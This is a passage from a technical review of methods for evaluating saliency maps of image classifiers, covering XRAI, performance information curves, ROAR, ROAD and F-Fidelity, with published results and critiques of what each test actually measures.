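or 2.9 kB. Recording the position and size of a single square takes a few bytes. A lossless file has to keep each sharp pixel in its place against the blur, so the file for the scattered map must include roughly this extra cost. For the 50 kB photograph above, it would move the point about 0.06 to the right without telling the network anything more about the subject. Real saliency maps are less scattered than random ones, so their extra cost is smaller.

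Position on the axis also depends on texture. Restoring a smooth patch of snow adds much less to the file than restoring the same area of fur. So if two regions help the network equally, the smoother one gives a better curve.

### How XRAI builds regions

XRAI starts with IG attributions and sums them over regions. Kapishnikov and colleagues had found that IG can give a single pixel an attribution of zero even when changing that pixel would sharply change the output (see the section on Perturbation-ε). Sums over larger regions were more reliable in their examples.

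The method computes IG with both a black and a white baseline. With only the black baseline, the map for a photograph of a black beetle marked the bright background and missed the middle of the beetle. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a pixel's distances from black and from white add up to 1, so using both baselines gives dark and bright pixels the same total weight.

XRAI then divides the photograph into segments of similar colour and texture, using a standard algorithm that doesn't involve the network. It does this six times with different settings, from fine to coarse, so that the result depends less on any one division. It ignores segments smaller than 20 pixels and widens the others by 5 pixels, so that each segment includes both sides of the edges around it. Together, the segments cover the photograph about six times.

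Finally, XRAI selects segments one at a time. Let M be the area selected so far, s a candidate segment, s∖M the part of s outside M, and Aᵢ the attribution of pixel i. The gain from adding s is

gain(s) = (1 / |s∖M|) × Σ Aᵢ, summed over the pixels i in s∖M

XRAI adds the segment with the highest gain and repeats until it has covered the image or has no segments left, ranking the segments in the order it adds them. Suppose a bird's head covers 1,000 pixels whose attributions add up to 0.3, and a coarser segment covers the whole bird, including the head, with 4,000 pixels whose attributions add up to 0.6. The gain per pixel is 0.0003 for the head and 0.00015 for the whole bird, so XRAI adds the head first. The remaining 3,000 pixels of the bird have a total attribution of 0.3, so their gain is 0.0001 per pixel. Kapishnikov and colleagues computed their published results with a variant that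 averages over the segment and the selected area together, and they note that the version described here can do better.

Summing attributions with their signs helps separate classes. In a photograph of a cat and a dog, changing the dog's pixels affects the cat's probability, because softmax probabilities must sum to one. A gradient map for "cat" therefore marks both animals. In one such photograph, IG's attributions for "cat" summed to a positive number over the cat and a negative number over the dog, so XRAI would rank the cat first and the dog late.

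XRAI's maps look tidy partly because their segments follow visible edges in the photograph. The network determines the order of the segments but not their outlines.

### Results for ResNet50 and Inception

Kapishnikov and colleagues compared XRAI with six versions of existing methods on ImageNet validation photographs. They added an edge detector and a random map as controls, neither of which uses the network. The table gives the areas under the curves.

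| Method | ResNet50 SIC | ResNet50 AIC | Inception SIC | Inception AIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XRAI | 0.749 | 0.728 | 0.720 | 0.727 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.760 | 0.727 | 0.703 | 0.724 |
| IG, black and white baselines | 0.575 | 0.579 | 0.601 | 0.634 |
| IG, four random baselines | 0.623 | 0.636 | 0.595 | 0.638 |
| IG, black baseline | 0.515 | 0.527 | 0.530 | 0.576 |
| Gradient | 0.521 | 0.532 | 0.480 | 0.543 |
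| Gradient times input | 0.315 | 0.392 | 0.298 | 0.409 |
| Edge detector | 0.473 | 0.552 | 0.403 | 0.514 |
| Random map | 0.445 | 0.473 | 0.278 | 0.401 |

The paper describes XRAI as outperforming the other methods, with Grad-CAM close behind. That holds for the two sets of curves it plots, SIC on Inception and AIC on ResNet50. But on ResNet50 SIC, Grad-CAM is ahead, 0.760 to 0.749. On AIC, XRAI leads by only 0.001 on ResNet50 and 0.003 on Inception, and the table gives no margins of error. The results support the claim that XRAI and Grad-CAM both score far higher than the pixel-level methods, but they don't show that XRAI is better than Grad-CAM.

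The controls did surprisingly well on ResNet50. The edge detector had an AIC area of 0.552, higher than IG with a black baseline (0.527) and the gradient (0.532). Both methods beat it on SIC and on Inception. Kapishnikov and colleagues observe that edges do well when a single object fills most of the picture, since most of the edges then belong to the object. Many ImageNet photographs are like this. Because an edge detector can score 0.552, an AIC area of about 0.53 on this network is not evidence of faithfulness, though this doesn't prove that IG's map is no better than the edge detector's.

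Gradient times input did worse than the random map on ResNet50, on both curves, and only slightly better on Inception. Kapishnikov and colleagues cite the random map's low scores as evidence that performance depends on which pixels return, not on the blurred background. The comparison with gradient times input weakens this argument, because a map computed from the network should beat random pixels if the test measures what the network uses. Either the map selects less useful pixels than chance does on ResNet50, or something other than the choice of pixels has a large effect on the area. The random map's SIC area was 0.445 on ResNet50 and 0.278 on Inception. A random map contains no information about either network, so this gap probably reflects how well each one handles speckled, blurry photographs.

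The choice of baseline affected scores more than the difference between XRAI and Grad-CAM did. IG's SIC score on ResNet50 rose from 0.515 with a black baseline to 0.623 with four random ones. XRAI nevertheless uses black and white baselines, because random ones produce a different map on every run and computation grows with the number of baselines.

### How much the axis contributes

A later experiment lets us compare the effect of regions with the effect of better attributions. In *Guided Integrated Gradients*, Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues (2021) proposed a version of IG that follows a path dependent on the network instead of a straight line from baseline to image. Each step changes only the pixels with the smallest slopes, such as the lowest 10%, to avoid collecting noise from steep areas that have little to do with the prediction. Optional anchor points keep the path near the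 straight line. Kapishnikov and colleagues measured SIC areas on three ImageNet networks and on one network for Open Images, another collection of photographs.

| Method | MobileNet | Inception | ResNet | ResNet, Open Images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge detector | 0.300 | 0.371 | 0.405 | 0.537 |
| Gradient | 0.368 | 0.431 | 0.510 | 0.595 |
| Plain IG | 0.402 | 0.499 | 0.544 | 0.694 |
| Guided IG, 40 anchors | 0.453 | 0.551 | 0.592 | 0.734 |
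| Grad-CAM | 0.691 | 0.739 | 0.763 | 0.662 |
| XRAI with IG | 0.671 | 0.736 | 0.755 | 0.843 |
| XRAI with Guided IG | 0.692 | 0.752 | 0.771 | 0.866 |

Grouping IG's attributions into regions raised the area under the curve by 0.149 to 0.269, while changing the path raised it by only 0.040 to 0.052. Grouping may improve the map itself, because adding up many noisy attributions cancels some of the noise. The gain may also come from measuring information by file size, because connected regions take up less space than scattered pixels. Neither paper reports a control that ranks XRAI's segments at random, which would help to separate these explanations. If such a map scored far above a map of random pixels, much of the gain would come from the shape of the regions alone.

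Grad-CAM performed better than the original XRAI on all three ImageNet networks here, but clearly worse on Open Images. XRAI with Guided IG matched Grad-CAM on MobileNet and did slightly better on the other two ImageNet networks. The ImageNet results agree with the 2019 result for ResNet50 SIC, while the Open Images result shows that the ranking of the two methods depends on the photographs and the network.

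Yang and colleagues provide more direct evidence about the axis because they plotted the same kind of curves against two measures of information, compressed file size and multi-scale structural similarity (MS-SSIM). MS-SSIM rates how alike two pictures look at several levels of detail and equals 1 for identical pictures. They preferred MS-SSIM because it spread the bokeh images more evenly over the bins and gave smoother curves. The table shows AIC areas for ResNet101V2.

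| Method | Against file size | Against MS-SSIM |
|---|---|---|
| BlurIG | 0.198 | 0.215 |
| IG | 0.177 | 0.235 |
| Guided IG | 0.163 | 0.243 |

The order of the three methods reverses completely when MS-SSIM replaces file size as the measure of information. BlurIG has the largest area against file size on all 11 networks tested, and Guided IG has the largest area against MS-SSIM on all 11. The same is true of SIC. The attribution methods, thresholds and blur were the same in both experiments, so changing the measure was enough to change which method ranked first. MS-SSIM is no more neutral than file size, since its designers meant it to match human judgements of similarity, and a network may use details that people overlook.

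Some differences between methods remain when the axis changes, and an improvement on both axes is better evidence than a large lead on one. Yang and colleagues' method, IDGI, takes any path from a baseline to the image and, at each step, divides the change in output among the pixels in proportion to their squared slopes. Adding it to IG, Guided IG or BlurIG increased the area under both curves on every network, with both measures of information. For plain IG on ResNet50V2, for example, AIC rose from 0.162 to 0.253 against file size and from 0.225 to 0.277 against MS-SSIM.

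### Agreement with the eye and with object location

Kapishnikov and colleagues defend PICs by arguing that the rankings match what people see and what localisation tests measure. For the visual comparison, they show maps at a fixed threshold. With 20% of a photograph of two terriers restored, XRAI selects both dogs, IG gives grainy patches, and the edge detector selects a lot of background. Grad-CAM tends to start at one spot and grow outwards, and with two animals it often centres on the space between them.

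These pictures show how the methods behave, but a test's agreement with them is evidence only of plausibility. People prefer compact maps that cover the animal, and the axis was designed so that compact maps would not be at a disadvantage. The test can therefore give high scores to the maps people prefer even if those maps don't show what the network uses.

The localisation test compares each map with a hand-drawn outline of the object. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen pixel on the object ranks above a randomly chosen pixel outside it. F1 combines the share of the object that the map covers with the share of the map that lies on the object. Mean absolute error is the average difference between the map and the outline.

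| Method | AUC (higher is better) | F1 (higher is better) | Mean absolute error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| XRAI | 0.836 | 0.786 | 0.149 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.742 | 0.715 | 0.194 |
| IG, black and white baselines | 0.729 | 0.681 | 0.216 |
| IG, black baseline | 0.710 | 0.674 | 0.219 |
| IG, four random baselines | 0.709 | 0.674 | 0.223 |

Kapishnikov and colleagues describe the localisation rankings as similar to those from PICs and suggest using PICs in place of localisation tests when no outlines are available. The two region-level methods beat IG on both, but the rankings otherwise agree only loosely. XRAI is far better than Grad-CAM at localisation but almost level with it on PICs. IG with four random baselines ranks last at localisation, yet its PIC areas are well above those of IG with a black baseline. The comparison covers only five methods, three of which are versions of IG,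 and leaves out the edge detector and the random map.

Larger experiments also suggest that neither test should be used in place of the other. In Yang and colleagues' results, BlurIG had a larger area under the AIC curve, plotted against file size, than IG and Guided IG on all 11 networks, but it had the best localisation AUC of the three on only five. In the Guided IG experiments on Open Images, Grad-CAM had a localisation AUC of 0.474, below the 0.5 expected from chance and below every other method, including the edge detector. However, its area under the SIC curve was 0.662, higher than that of the edge detector, the gradient and BlurIG.

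This disagreement may count in favour of PICs. They run the network on the restored pixels, so they can in principle give a high score to a faithful map that marks the background, even though a localisation test would penalise that map. Kapishnikov and colleagues validated PICs only on ordinary networks, for which nobody knows the correct map. A more convincing validation would use a network whose evidence is known, such as the classifier that recognised wolves by the snow, and check whether a map that marks the snow gets a larger area under the curve than one that marks the animal.

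### Versions for other kinds of data

Several researchers have kept the idea of restoring salient parts but replaced the blur, the file size or the measure of performance. *Contrastive Integrated Gradients* (Vu, Vo and colleagues, 2025) adapts the curves to pathology slides, which are so large that software cuts them into patches and classifies each slide from numerical summaries of its patches. Doctors label the whole slide, which counts as positive if even one patch contains a tumour. Learning from such labels is called multiple instance learning (MIL), and the new curves are called MIL-AIC and MIL-SIC.

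For a slide with a tumour, the test starts with patches from healthy slides instead of a blurred image, then replaces them with patches from the slide itself, most salient first. MIL-AIC records whether the network gives the correct label at each step, and MIL-SIC records the probability of that label. The horizontal axis shows these steps instead of compressed image sizes. The steps begin with the top 1, 2 and 3 patches, continue to the top 500, and end with percentages of the slide up to 99%. The first ten patches take up ten of about 36 steps, so the area under the curve depends heavily on the highest-ranked patches.

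That suits a slide whose label can change after a few patches, but it tests only whether the top patches are sufficient. A map that ranks one clear tumour patch first can score very well even if it misses other tumours. Vu and colleagues also restrict the test to slides with tumours. For a healthy slide, the test would start with tumour patches, and the prediction would stay wrong until healthy patches had replaced nearly all of them, however good the map was.

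Their own method, contrastive IG, follows the change in all the raw class scores relative to the baseline, instead of the score of one class. On a dataset of lymph nodes from breast cancer patients, with a classifier called CLAM, it had a MIL-AIC of 0.950, against 0.891 for IG, 0.893 for the gradient and 0.356 for random patches. With a simpler classifier, contrastive IG, IG and the gradient were nearly tied, at 0.965, 0.962 and 0.961. On papillary kidney cancer with CLAM, contrastive IG scored 0.204, while IG scored 0.093, about the same as random patches at 0.092. How clearly the curves separate the methods therefore varies with the dataset and classifier.

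The IG methods use patches from the opposite class as their baseline, and the test also starts from such patches. This could favour them over methods without a baseline, but it doesn't seem to help much in these results, since the plain gradient scores about the same as IG on the lymph nodes.

Vision-language models need a different measure of performance because they write text about an image instead of choosing from a list of classes. Such a model may describe a coucal as "a bird", which is correct but vague, and scoring it as right or wrong would lose that distinction. Bousselham, Boggust and colleagues (2026), in *DEX-AR*, therefore measure how well the model predicts a fixed correct answer. If the answer consists of T tokens (words or parts of words), and pₜ is the probability that the model gives to token t after seeing the image and the earlier tokens, the perplexity is

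PPL = exp((1/T) × Σₜ −log pₜ)

Lower perplexity means the model assigns higher probabilities to the answer's tokens. If an answer has two tokens with probabilities of 0.5 each, the perplexity is 2. If hiding part of the image lowers one of these probabilities to 0.125, the perplexity rises to 4.

Bousselham and colleagues measured perplexity in deletion tests, run in both orders, and in a perplexity information curve, their version of the PIC. They compared DEX-AR, a method that uses gradients with respect to the model's attention weights, with seven other methods on BakLLaVA, a model that answers questions about images. The table shows some of the results on ImageNet. Perplexity rises as predictions get worse, so the better direction in the deletion tests is the reverse of the usual one.

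| Method | Information curve (higher is better) | Most salient removed first (higher is better) | Least salient removed first (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DEX-AR | 0.72 | 18.10 | 2.48 |
| Attention rollout | 0.69 | 6.13 | 3.12 |
| RISE | 0.65 | 6.39 | 3.87 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.64 | 7.49 | 4.39 |
| IG | 0.44 | 13.50 | 12.77 |

DEX-AR ranks first on all three measures, which makes its lead more credible than if it led only on the information curve. The order of the other methods depends on the test. Attention rollout, which combines attention weights across layers without using gradients, ranks second of the eight methods on the information curve but last on the deletion test that removes the most salient pixels first. IG ranks last on the information curve and second on that deletion test.

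IG's grainy maps could partly explain its low score on the information curve, but the third column suggests that its ranking is also a problem. Removing the pixels that IG ranks lowest raises perplexity almost as much as removing those it ranks highest, so on this model its ranking hardly separates important pixels from unimportant ones. Someone who ran only the deletion test that removes the most salient pixels first would have missed this and judged IG the second-best method.

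## How the replacement for removed pixels affects the score

In deletion curves, insertion curves and PICs, a score may drop because evidence is gone or because the altered image is unlike the training data, as with the husky on black paint. A drop caused only by the second reason is not evidence that the saliency map marked the right pixels.

In *F-Fidelity*, Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024) set random pixels to zero in photographs from CIFAR-100, a collection of very small images in 100 classes. A ResNet's accuracy fell from 73.2% to 56.7% with 5% of the pixels zeroed, and to 41.8% with 10%. After some extra training on images with randomly zeroed pixels, the network reached 73.0% with 10% zeroed. The other 90% of the pixels therefore still contained nearly all the evidence for the class, and most of the original drop came from how the network handled zeroed pixels.

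Gaps can affect a ranking of attribution methods because they harm some curves more than others, depending on the pattern of the removed pixels. This is probably why a random map beat RISE in the deletion test of Danese and colleagues. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) concludes that both the loss of information and the isolation of the remaining pixels make the score fall. *EvalAttAI* (2023) credits a method only if accuracy drops significantly more than under random removal. This control is useful, but it does not fully separate the two effects because random pixels form a different pattern from those a saliency map selects.

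### What each replacement leaves behind

Removing a pixel means giving it another value, and the choice of value determines how much information disappears. The table compares the main options.

| Replacement | What remains of the removed content | Typical side effect |
|---|---|---|
| Black or another fixed colour | Nothing, except where the content already had that colour | Hard edges and flat patches |
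| Mean colour of the dataset | Nothing, except where the content was already close to the mean | Flat patches, usually with weaker edges |
| Mean colour of each region | The region's overall colour | Little change if regions are small |
| Random noise | Nothing | Grain that photographs rarely contain |
| Blur | Colours and coarse layout | Loss of fine detail |
| Filling from neighbouring pixels | Whatever the neighbours predict | Smooth patches |
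| A generative network | Whatever the network can reconstruct | Invented details |

Replacing removed pixels with a fixed colour makes the test stronger in some parts of the image than in others. A black patch barely changes a black beetle but creates a sharp edge on snow. IG has a similar problem with a black baseline, so if a tester uses black for both, the saliency map and the test will both miss the beetle.

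*Interpretable Representations in Explainable AI* (2020) compared eight ways to colour in segments of a photograph: six fixed colours, a random colour for each segment, and the mean colour of each segment. As more segments were replaced, the mean colour changed the probability of the top class less than the other options did. The difference was larger with finer segments, because a small segment is nearly uniform and its mean is close to the original. With one pixel per segment, the mean colour would leave the photograph unchanged. The mean colour hides less, but the experiment can't show how much of the other colours' larger effect came from hiding evidence and how much came from adding unnatural patches.

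Unlike black, noise and neighbour filling, blur takes its values partly from the pixels it is meant to remove. Trędowicz and colleagues, who use blur while searching for a SEAMS mask, note that it preserves the layout of the scene and reduces artefacts, but leaves texture statistics and colour correlations visible. They mix in a distorted copy of the photograph so that the search cannot rely on these remnants. Danese and colleagues want to keep coarse content when they compute their maps, so they replace each pixel with the mean of its block in a 16 by 16 grid.

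Inpainting fills a gap with values that fit its surroundings. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) uses a standard inpainting algorithm in its pixel-flipping tests to limit erratic behaviour on unnatural images. The review *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) does the same with VGG-16 and ResNet-50, but the problem remained. IG's curve fell fastest at first and then levelled off. The review connects this with adversarial examples, images with small changes that mislead a network, and notes that occlusion and LRP did not run into them. A steep early drop for IG may therefore mean that the pixels to which the network is most sensitive have been removed, while the object is still plainly visible.

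### ROAR: removing pixels and retraining

Another approach is to keep an unnatural replacement and train a network to expect it. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2019), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, argue that a replacement value is uninformative only if the network has learned to treat it that way. Their test, ROAR (remove and retrain), has these steps:

1. Compute a saliency map for every training and test image.
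2. In each image, replace a fixed share of the pixels, most salient first, with the mean colour.
3. Train a new network from random initial weights on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images.
5. Repeat for other shares, and train several networks for each share to check how much the accuracy varies.

A good map should make accuracy fall quickly, because the new network must classify images without the most useful pixels. Hooker and colleagues removed 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the pixels and trained five ResNet-50 networks for each setting. They used ImageNet, Birdsnap (photographs of bird species) and Food-101 (photographs of dishes). Their controls were random removal and an edge detector.

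Photographs contain far more evidence than a network needs to classify them. With a random 90% of the pixels removed, a retrained ResNet-50 still reached 63.53% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 76.68% on intact images. Without retraining, the same removal reduced accuracy to 0.5%. Ordinary deletion curves are measured without retraining, so a reader would attribute almost all of that drop to missing evidence.

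Gradient maps, guided backpropagation and IG all did worse than random removal on all three datasets and at every removal level, with the widest gap at 90%. They also did no better than the edge detector, although all three had appeared to work without retraining. Their results were close to each other. With 90% of pixels removed, the best and worst of the three differed by 3.62 percentage points on ImageNet, 4.22 on Birdsnap and 5.17 on Food-101.

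Averaging noisy maps with SmoothGrad did not help, and for gradients and IG it made the result worse. Two variants of SmoothGrad did far better than random removal. SmoothGrad-squared squares each noisy map before averaging, and VarGrad takes the variance of the noisy maps instead of their mean. Both ignore signs, so a pixel with a large negative value ranks near the top. Ignoring signs can't fully explain the improvement, because squaring a single map made it only slightly better than random. Hooker and colleagues observed that the two variants tend to remove whole objects, while the other methods remove pixels scattered over the image, but they could not explain why.

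### What the retrained network measures

ROAR tests a network that did not produce the maps. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that if accuracy drops, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network too. High accuracy is weaker evidence that the original network did not rely on the removed pixels. For the classifier that recognised wolves by the snow, a faithful map marks the snow, so ROAR removes it from every photograph. The retrained network can then learn to tell the animals apart by their faces, and its accuracy may hardly fall. ROAR would give the map a poor score even though the original classifier depended on the snow.

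The artificial data that Hooker and colleagues use to justify retraining show the same difference. Only four of the 16 inputs in each example carry information about the label, and the worst possible ranking puts those four last. Without retraining, a linear model's accuracy drops soon after removal begins, which makes this ranking look good. With retraining, accuracy stays level until 75% of the inputs are gone and removal reaches the informative ones.

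Hooker and colleagues conclude that retraining exposes the bad ranking. But all 16 inputs contain a shared random disturbance, and a least-squares model generally gives weight to the 12 "uninformative" inputs because they help it subtract that disturbance from the other four. Removing them damages the model because it uses them, so a map that marks them as important is partly right about that model. ROAR correctly measures which inputs carry information about the label, but this is a property of the data, while a saliency map is supposed to describe a particular model.

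Redundant evidence causes a related problem, as it does in ordinary deletion tests. If the tester removes one of two goldfish from an image, a retrained network can still use the other. Hooker and colleagues therefore measure accuracy at several levels of removal and look for a sudden drop, which would show where the last copy of the evidence was removed.

Retraining also takes a lot of computation. Hooker and colleagues tested 18 methods at five levels on three datasets with five runs each, which amounts to 1,350 training runs. Someone debugging a single network is unlikely to do this, and they would also have to compute saliency maps for all the training images.

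### How the shape of the gap reveals the class

Retraining creates a further problem, because the new network can learn from where pixels were removed. Suppose an object appears on the left in one class and on the right in the other. A good map marks the object, and the tester paints it grey. The retrained network can still classify every image correctly by checking which side is grey, so the map gets the worst possible score even though it marked the right pixels.

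Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, analyse this effect with mutual information, written I(A; B), which measures how many bits of uncertainty about one quantity disappear when we learn another. Let C be the class, M the mask that records which pixels the tester removed, and x′ the image after filling. Then

I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′)

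The left side is the class information in the filled image, which limits the accuracy of any retrained network. With two equally common classes, for instance, the best possible classifier has an accuracy of at least (1 + I)/2 if the filled image contains I bits of class information. The first term on the right is the information in the remaining pixel values once we know the mask, and this is what the test should measure. The second term is the information in the mask alone. The last term is the information that the mask would add to the filled image. It offsets the second term, but it is zero if the mask is fully visible in the filled image.

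In the left-right example, the remaining pixels are plain background, so the first term is 0. The mask reveals the class completely, so the second term is 1 bit. With grey paint, the last term is 0 and the total is 1 bit, which is enough for perfect accuracy. If the filling hid the gap perfectly, the last term would be 1 bit and the total would be 0, which is the correct result for an image that no longer contains the object.

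Rong and colleagues checked whether this happens with real maps by training a ResNet-18 on masks alone, without pixel values. The masks were made for images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes. For IG with SmoothGrad, accuracy reached almost 80%, compared with about 85% for a network trained on the full images. A small network trained to detect filled pixels made almost no mistakes when they were filled with the mean colour, so a retrained classifier could easily recover the mask.

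This offers another explanation for ROAR's most striking result, that saliency maps can score worse than random removal. A random mask contains no class information, but the mask from a saliency map may contain a lot, which can keep accuracy high after the most salient pixels are removed. The experiment on masks used CIFAR-10 and didn't measure leakage on ImageNet. Still, a map that scores worse than random under ROAR isn't necessarily less faithful than a random one.

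Rong and colleagues extend this criticism to tests that use a fixed colour without retraining, including RISE's. The criticism is weaker there, because without retraining the network cannot learn what the masks mean. The shape of a gap affects the network's output only if it resembles something in the original training data, as when an oval gap looks like a balloon.

### ROAD: filling pixels from their neighbours

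To hide the mask, Rong and colleagues estimate each missing pixel from the eight pixels around it. They call the method noisy linear imputation. For a missing pixel x, the equation is

x = (n₁ + n₂ + n₃ + n₄)/6 + (d₁ + d₂ + d₃ + d₄)/12

Here n₁ to n₄ are the values of the pixels above, below, left and right of the gap, and d₁ to d₄ are those of the four diagonal neighbours. A direct neighbour counts twice as much as a diagonal one, and the eight weights add up to 1. Any neighbours that are also missing become unknowns in the same system of equations, which the program solves for all the missing pixels together. It then adds a little random noise so that a network can't identify filled pixels by their exact match to the weighted mean.

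Suppose two missing pixels lie side by side across a vertical edge, with p on the left and q on the right. The known pixels have a brightness of 0.2 to the left of the edge and 0.8 to the right. The equations then reduce to p = 0.267 + q/6 and q = 0.567 + p/6, which give about 0.37 for p and 0.63 for q. The filling removes the hard boundary that a grey patch would create, but it also softens the edge.

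ROAD (remove and debias) uses this filling and skips retraining. The effect on accuracy is large, as with IG with SmoothGrad on CIFAR-10. That test removes the most salient pixels first, and the original network is 84.5% accurate on intact images.

| Replacement | Retrained? | 10% removed | 50% removed | 90% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean colour | No | 44.1% | 14.7% | 10.9% |
| Noisy linear | No | 67.7% | 45.6% | 24.6% |
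| Generative network | No | 74.5% | 66.6% | 25.5% |
| Mean colour | Yes | 74.9% | 75.0% | 65.2% |
| Noisy linear | Yes | 69.7% | 67.5% | 60.4% |
| Generative network | Yes | 74.8% | 70.7% | 59.4% |

Without retraining, replacing half the pixels with the mean colour brings the network's accuracy close to the 10% expected from chance, while noisy linear filling leaves it at 45.6%. With retraining, mean colour gives the higher accuracy, by 7.5 points at 50%. Noisy linear filling adds only random noise to the remaining pixels, so the filled image can't contain more class information than the mean-colour image, from which a network can recover both those pixels and the mask. We would expect the 7.5-point gap if the retrained network had been using the shape of the mean-colour patches.

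Rong and colleagues then ranked eight attribution methods and computed the rank correlations between different versions of the test.

| Rankings compared | CIFAR-10, mean colour | CIFAR-10, noisy linear | CIFAR-10, generative | Food-101, mean colour | Food-101, noisy linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoRF and LeRF, retrained | −0.01 | 0.61 | 0.32 | −0.26 | 0.26 |
| MoRF and LeRF, not retrained | 0.01 | 0.58 | −0.07 | 0.32 | −0.03 |
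| Retrained and not, MoRF | 0.15 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.12 | 0.81 |
| Retrained and not, LeRF | 0.09 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

When removed pixels are filled in by noisy linear imputation, retraining the classifier hardly changes the ranking of saliency methods on either dataset. This justifies skipping retraining, which is the slowest step. Evaluating IG on CIFAR-10 took 3,903 seconds with ROAR, which retrains the classifier, and 33 seconds with ROAD.

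The evidence that ROAD makes the two removal orders agree is less general. On CIFAR-10 the correlation rises from 0.01 to 0.58, but on Food-101, without retraining, it falls from 0.32 to −0.03. Rong and colleagues note that the Food-101 curves lie close together, so small differences can change the ranking. They also suggest that perfect agreement may not be desirable, because a method could be better at finding irrelevant pixels than relevant ones.

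The two removal orders can also disagree for reasons other than leakage. The generative network hides the mask best of the three replacements, yet without retraining its two orders don't agree at all on CIFAR-10. This may be partly because the network invents content. In one example it gave a dog new markings, and with 90% of the pixels missing it produced visible artefacts. It also needs its own training and tuning, so Rong and colleagues recommend the linear method.

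The choice of filling can reverse a conclusion about attribution methods. With noisy linear filling on CIFAR-10, IG with SmoothGrad ranked first among four versions of IG and IG with VarGrad ranked last, in both removal orders. Using ROAR on larger photographs, Hooker and colleagues had found VarGrad far better than SmoothGrad. The different datasets may explain some of this disagreement, but it is still a reason to treat ROAR's ranking as provisional.

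### Fine-tuning on masked images

F-Fidelity, a method by Zheng and colleagues, fine-tunes a copy of the network on images with up to 10% of their pixels missing at random, so the copy can't learn from the shape of any saliency map. Because the masks are random, they contain no class information, and the same copy can be used to test every attribution method.

The test itself must then stay within what the copy has learned to handle. To check the top s pixels of a map, the tester removes a random half of them, or 10% of the whole image if that is fewer. An image of 32 by 32 has 1,024 pixels. For the top 10%, the tester removes 51 of 102 pixels. For the top 50%, half would be 256 pixels, so the limit applies and the tester removes only 102. Repeating this 50 times per image and averaging gives

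FFid⁺ = (accuracy on the original images) − (accuracy after removal from the top s pixels)

A high value is good. FFid⁻ does the same for the pixels outside the top s, and there a low value is good.

Zheng and colleagues checked the scores on maps whose order of quality they knew. They took maps from one method and replaced increasing shares of them with random noise, from 0% to 100%, assuming that more noise makes a map worse. If a test works, its score for removing salient pixels should fall as noise increases, which gives a correlation of −1. A correlation of +1 means that the test gives the noisiest map the highest score. The table shows the results for ResNets. R-Fidelity, an earlier method, also removes random subsets but doesn't fine-tune the network.

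| Test | CIFAR-100, SmoothGrad-squared | CIFAR-100, Grad-CAM | Tiny ImageNet, SmoothGrad-squared | Tiny ImageNet, Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain removal | −0.68 | 0.81 | −0.69 | −0.97 |
| ROAR | −0.66 | 0.99 | −0.83 | 0.63 |
| R-Fidelity | −1.00 | 0.20 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| F-Fidelity | −1.00 | −0.60 | −1.00 | −1.00 |

On CIFAR-100, plain removal and ROAR ranked the Grad-CAM maps in almost reverse order. For plain removal, a likely reason is that noise breaks Grad-CAM's compact patches into scattered dots, which disturb the network more. Zheng and colleagues attribute ROAR's result to leakage and possibly incomplete training. In three of the four columns, R-Fidelity did as well as F-Fidelity, so removing fewer pixels was enough there. Fine-tuning helped only for Grad-CAM on CIFAR-100, and even then the order was imperfect. With LayerCAM, a related method, F-Fidelity scored only −0.26.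 When the tester removed the least salient pixels instead, all four tests ordered the maps in the table correctly.

These experiments show that F-Fidelity can detect noise in a map, which is easier than ranking two different methods. Zheng and colleagues also compared Grad-CAM with plain gradients on 500 ImageNet photographs, and the FFid⁺ scores were 0.112 for Grad-CAM and 0.067 for the gradient. They treat this as confirmation of the metric because they expected Grad-CAM's more focused maps to be better, but a focused map can look plausible without showing what the network used. The comparison also used images the network had trained on.

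F-Fidelity can also estimate how many pixels matter. Suppose a digit covers 25% of an image and a perfect map ranks all its pixels first. Once s passes 20% of the image, the tester removes a fixed 10% of the image. When s passes 25%, some of the removed pixels come from the background and the score starts to fall, so the turning point gives the size of the digit. Zheng and colleagues proved this for an idealised case in which pixels fall into distinct tiers of importance. Tests on coloured digits agreed with the proof, though the transitions were smoother.

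The objection that the tester has changed the network still applies, but less strongly. Fine-tuning barely altered the ResNet's accuracy on intact CIFAR-100 images, but it lowered a vision transformer's accuracy from 50.3% to 46.9%. Heavier masking during fine-tuning made networks more accurate on damaged images but reduced their agreement with the original network's predictions. Zheng and colleagues chose 10% masking as a compromise. Their method took 4,026 seconds to evaluate two attribution methods on Tiny ImageNet, compared with 7,378 for ROAR, and each further attribution method adds only about 550 seconds. It still needs much more computation than ROAD, which requires no training.

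*Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* (2024) proposes another test that matches the training images to the test images, called the in-domain single-deletion score. The test also avoids leakage and doesn't need a separate network for each attribution method. It is also meant to compare attributions across networks, which ordinary deletion curves do badly because their scores can change when only the confidence of a network's probabilities changes.

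Some networks don't need these remedies. Zheng and colleagues suggest measuring accuracy with 5% and 10% of the input missing at random before choosing a test. The accuracy of one of their text classifiers fell only from 82.5% to 79.8%, and plain removal already ranked the noisy maps correctly for that classifier.

### What blurring solves for performance information curves

PICs fill the non-salient part of a photograph with blur, which avoids black patches and keeps the colours natural. For a compact map, the result can look like a portrait with the background out of focus, and the training data may include similar photographs. A grainy map leaves isolated sharp pixels on a blurred scene, a pattern that cameras don't produce. The shift from the training distribution is therefore probably larger for IG, whose maps are grainy, than for XRAI or Grad-CAM. This would favour region-based methods,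 in addition to any advantage they get because PICs measure information by file size.

Blur also leaves some of the evidence in place. In a blurred photograph of a wolf in snow, the snow is still a large white area. If the classifier relies on that area, its wolf probability may be high before the tester restores any pixels. Sharpening the snow will then add little, so marking it correctly will barely improve a map's score. Because PICs can only give a map credit for marking evidence that the blur destroys, a tester should report the network's performance on the fully blurred images along with the curves.

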